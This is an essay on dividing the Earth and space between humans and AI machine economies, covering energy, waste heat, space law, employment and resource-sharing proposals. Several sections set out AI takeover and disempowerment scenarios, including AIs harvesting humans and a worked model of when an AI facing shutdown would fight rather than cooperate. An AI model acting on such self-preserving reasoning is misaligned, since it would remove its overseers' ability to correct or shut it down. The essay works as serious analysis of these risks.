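Keeping people alive takes little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. If crops turned 1% of sunlight into food, an area the size of California could in principle feed everyone. Real farms use many times more land, but machines that cared only slightly about people could produce food more efficiently and keep the rest of the planet for themselves.

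People in enclaves might still have a lot of work. If they grew their own food and ran their own clinics, nearly everyone would have a job. If machines delivered the food, residents would need to do only the work they wanted from one another, but they would starve if the deliveries stopped. Enclaves also have no natural minimum size, because once machines have taken most of the Earth, they can take half of what is left for the same reasons.

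People could lose everything violently or gradually. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a violent case. Two AI systems built to run companies become the world's government after a war in which many people side with them. The systems create a robot economy that doesn't need people, then harvest all living things, including the surviving humans, as fuel and building material. Mowshowitz expects gradual disempowerment even if AI does what its users want, and thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long.

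### The timing problem

The Earth is a negligible part of an economy that already fills the solar system, but the machine economy will start out on Earth, and at first nearly everything it can use will be here. The share of its potential resources that it gives up by leaving the Earth to people is

E/(E + S),

where E is what the Earth would be worth to it and S is what it can use in space. The table assumes that S starts at 1% of E and doubles every year.

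| Resources in space compared with the Earth's | Share given up by sparing the Earth | Years from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0 |
| Equal | 50% | 7 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 17 |
| 2.2 billion times | 0.000000045% | 38 |

People would have to make the deal in the early years, before the machines grew too strong to bargain with, but that is also when the machines would lose the most by agreeing to it.

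Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. That delay would be trivial to an AI that planned to operate for billions of years. But an AI that valued everything 1% less for each month it had to wait would lose 1% of what it wanted if it waited a month, which is far more than a billionth.

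Competition could have the same effect on patient AIs. If two of them doubled their industry every month and only one paused for a month for people's sake, the one that paused would end up half the size of its rival. Neither would want to pause alone, even though each might prefer that both did.

Waste heat would limit how much industry the Earth could hold while people lived here. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. People now use about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts from the Sun. If industry released 1,200 terawatts, or 1% of what the Earth absorbs, the planet would eventually warm by about 2°C, on top of any warming from greenhouse gases. Energy use would reach that level in about 22 years if it grew by 20% a year. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, since most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the Earth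 anyway, but they take up land.

This gives a growing machine economy a reason to move into space only if whoever runs it wants the Earth to stay habitable. A data center could keep running in heat that would kill most crops, so people would have to impose the limit themselves.

*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* (Potapov, 2026) argues that AIs would be less likely to fight for the Earth if they could leave it. An AI that people can shut down has a reason to attack them, but it could also escape the danger by building its own industry elsewhere. Until that industry could supply itself, the AI would need precision parts and equipment from Earth, and a war would cut them off.

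The argument depends a lot on how long leaving takes. Take an AI that gets 1 unit of value for each year it runs, values each year 1% less than the one before, and faces a 1% chance each year that people shut it down. Staying under human control forever is worth about 50 to it, and running without that risk is worth 100, so it will fight if its losses from fighting would be below 50. If it could get out of people's reach in 10 years, cooperating until then would be worth 91, and it would fight only if its losses would be below 9. If leaving took 100 years, cooperating would be worth only 57, and it would fight if its losses would be below 43. Potapov thinks that a self-sufficient machine economy, perhaps on Mars, could take from a few decades to a century to build, even with much better robots.

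People also might not want to let the AI leave the Earth. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a single country or company could use the solar system's resources, including perhaps a billion times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, to outgrow and dominate everyone else. An independent machine economy could do the same to all countries at once. But if people threaten to shut the AI down before it leaves, they restore its reason to fight.

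Potapov suggests tying each stage of the AI's expansion to limits on what it may do, and rewarding it with access to essential supplies from Earth. This might work while the AI still needed the supplies. Afterwards people would face the same commitment problem with a much stronger partner. Potapov accepts this and says that the AI's values would then matter most, though the AI would at least no longer need the Earth or fear being shut down.

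### What people would have to control

People who wanted to keep the Earth would first need to control its land. The machine economy could outbid almost any farmer, so people might have to forbid it to buy land and let it rent only certain sites for limited periods. They would also need to cap its energy use, for example at a level that kept waste heat well below 1,200 terawatts.

Orbits and sunlight would need separate rules. Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* gives a count of about 15,000 satellites and a forecast of 100,000 by 2030. Even half a million satellites of 100 square meters each would block less than a millionth of the Earth's sunlight. Collisions are a more immediate danger. Their debris could destroy people's satellites and make it hard to launch new ones.

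But an economy that surrounded the Sun could easily darken the Earth by accident. Blocking 1% of Earth's sunlight would take 1.3 million square kilometers of collectors and cool the planet by about 2°C. *Splitting the Sun Equally*, which proposes giving everyone a share of the Sun's output, suggests heavy fees for anyone who blocks an inhabited planet's light.

Defense would be the hardest requirement. A rock one kilometer across that hit the Earth at 20 km a second would release about 75,000 megatons of energy, far more than all the world's nuclear weapons. Anyone with a large industry in space could learn to steer one. The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks the danger of war between planets is so serious that people shouldn't expand into space at all. Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, replies that stronger institutions could reduce the risk, starting with the United Nations or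 a world space agency and eventually becoming a federation of planets. But a federation works best when its members can resist one another, and people who had only the Earth couldn't resist a machine economy with a billion times as much energy.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) offers another way to enforce a deal. Every spacecraft that left the solar system would carry an AI guard, which would remain stronger than anything in the colony the spacecraft founded. The guard would stop the colonists from seizing what belonged to others and from launching more spacecraft without guards. It would have to prevent crimes rather than punish them, since news from another galaxy could take millions of years to arrive. The rules the guards enforced could include leaving the Earth alone, and similar guards could watch over industry closer to Earth.

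Forethought acknowledges that a flaw shared by all the guards could expose every colony at once, and that bad rules might last forever. It would probably oppose the idea unless people could be sure that the guards would enforce only a few narrow rules. People would also have to build the guards before the first spacecraft left, so the proposal still has the timing problem.

Finally, people would need to decide which machines could operate on Earth. A ban on data centers above a certain size would be fairly easy to check, but stopping someone from running a capable AI on ordinary computers would be much harder, particularly if AIs kept getting more efficient.

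### What space law allows

International law doesn't provide for dividing Earth and space between people and machines. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes space free for all countries to explore and use "on a basis of equality". It also bars countries from appropriating the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty over it, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. Since no government can own Mars, governments couldn't legally give it to the machines.

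The treaty is less clear about who owns resources extracted in space. A 2015 US law lets American companies own what they mine there, and Luxembourg has a similar law. Dozens of countries have signed the Artemis Accords, US-led principles under which extracting resources isn't in itself appropriation. On that reading, a company could collect a tenth of the Sun's light and own all the electricity without claiming any territory. Whoever got there first could take most of the benefit, which seems far from the spirit of "equality" in the treaty.

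The treaty requires each government to authorize and supervise what its companies do in space, so a government could refuse launches until the machine economy accepted terms that protected the Earth. But launch companies could look for a more permissive country, and any country can leave the treaty with a year's notice. The rules would also have little force over AIs already beyond the reach of every government.

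### Work on an Earth with or without advanced AI

On an Earth without advanced AI, people would do all the work again, with help from tractors and ordinary computers. Nurses could keep their jobs without a law reserving nursing for humans, and without patients who preferred a person, because there would be no robots to replace them. More than three billion people have jobs today, and this economy would need most of them. A closed human economy would be very difficult for a village, but the whole planet could have one, because it would have the mines, farms and factories to make its own antibiotics and MRI scanners.

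People would have to give up everything that machines could do better. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year. If AIs in space could cure half of these patients, a ban on their medicine would let nearly five million people die each year. Few governments would keep such a ban for long, and it would be cruel if they did. They could import the medicine alone, but they would need something to sell in return, and people would soon ask for the cures for dementia and heart disease too. Each exception would be reasonable but would leave fewer jobs for human researchers and doctors.

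On an Earth served by AI, people would get the cures at once, but the only jobs left would be those that people prefer humans to do or that are reserved for humans. Even if every adult wanted five hours a week of one-to-one time with a person, that would employ only about one adult in eight. The others would need income from property or transfers. They might be happier than the workers on an Earth without AI, but they would depend on the machines' owners, or the machines themselves, to keep treating them well.

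A ban on advanced AI on Earth might only work if an AI guarded the planet. Any country that broke the ban could become much richer and stronger than its neighbors, and human inspectors could easily miss a hidden system. The planet would also need protection from whatever was happening in space. One compromise would be an AI that enforced the ban and defended the Earth but did no other work. People would have their jobs back, but they would depend on an AI they couldn't overpower.

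Alternatively, some regions could keep AI out while others used it for everything, and people could move between them. This would be fairer to a teenager who was born in a region without AI and wanted to leave, or who had a disease that only machines could treat. But regions without AI would probably shrink if many young people left.

### Whether people should accept only the Earth

For someone who mainly wants a home, a family and useful work, keeping only the Earth might be a very good outcome. People today own nothing in other galaxies and don't feel poor because of it. More wealth also brings less and less pleasure when people spend it on things like bigger houses. The Earth would remain a good home for a long time, but the Sun is slowly getting brighter and will probably make the planet too hot for people in roughly a billion years, unless someone shades or moves it.

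*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* regards the same outcome as an enormous loss. About four billion galaxies are within reach, and humanity is the only known civilization that could claim them. If AIs took nearly all of them, people might live in great comfort, but their small share of the matter and energy would limit how long their civilization could last and how far individuals could develop. The essay also argues that people don't need to build AGI soon to secure a good future, because humanity could wait a thousand years and still claim most of those galaxies if it avoided destroying itself in the meantime.

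This argument is strongest for people who want their descendants to live for millions of years or to become far more capable than any human. People who don't share those hopes, particularly those who are ill now, may see little reason to give up the benefits of AI for a thousand years. But the present generation would also be deciding for everyone born later, some of whom might want more than the Earth.

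A third position is that people should get a fair share of space even if machines do all the work there. *Splitting the Sun Equally* would give each of nine billion people an equal share of the Sun's output, and companies that collected more than their share would rent the excess. Each share would be about a quarter of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. In the epilogue of *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a prediction, people receive claims on resources far beyond the solar system, which they can sell.

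*Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* argues that letting people sell their claims would allow those who were rich before AGI to buy up the universe. After the Soviet Union collapsed, ordinary Russians received shares in state companies, but many sold them cheaply and a few people gained control. The essay proposes either banning sales or distributing only the nearest 1,000 light-years now and leaving the rest for later generations. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter doubts that most people would sell, because there might not be enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority's claims. Another commenter, responding to the worry that religious fanatics would get large parts of the universe, points to the scenario's rules against slavery and torture.

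*On Owning Galaxies* calls the discussion a failure of imagination because it assumes that human property rights would survive superintelligent AI. That is a serious objection to claims on distant galaxies, which people could neither use nor defend. A share of the Sun would be more useful to them, because the rent could pay for human services on Earth, such as nursing and piano lessons. If machines used all of the Sun's light and paid a billionth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, one person's share would bring in about $10,000 a day for as long as the machines kept paying.
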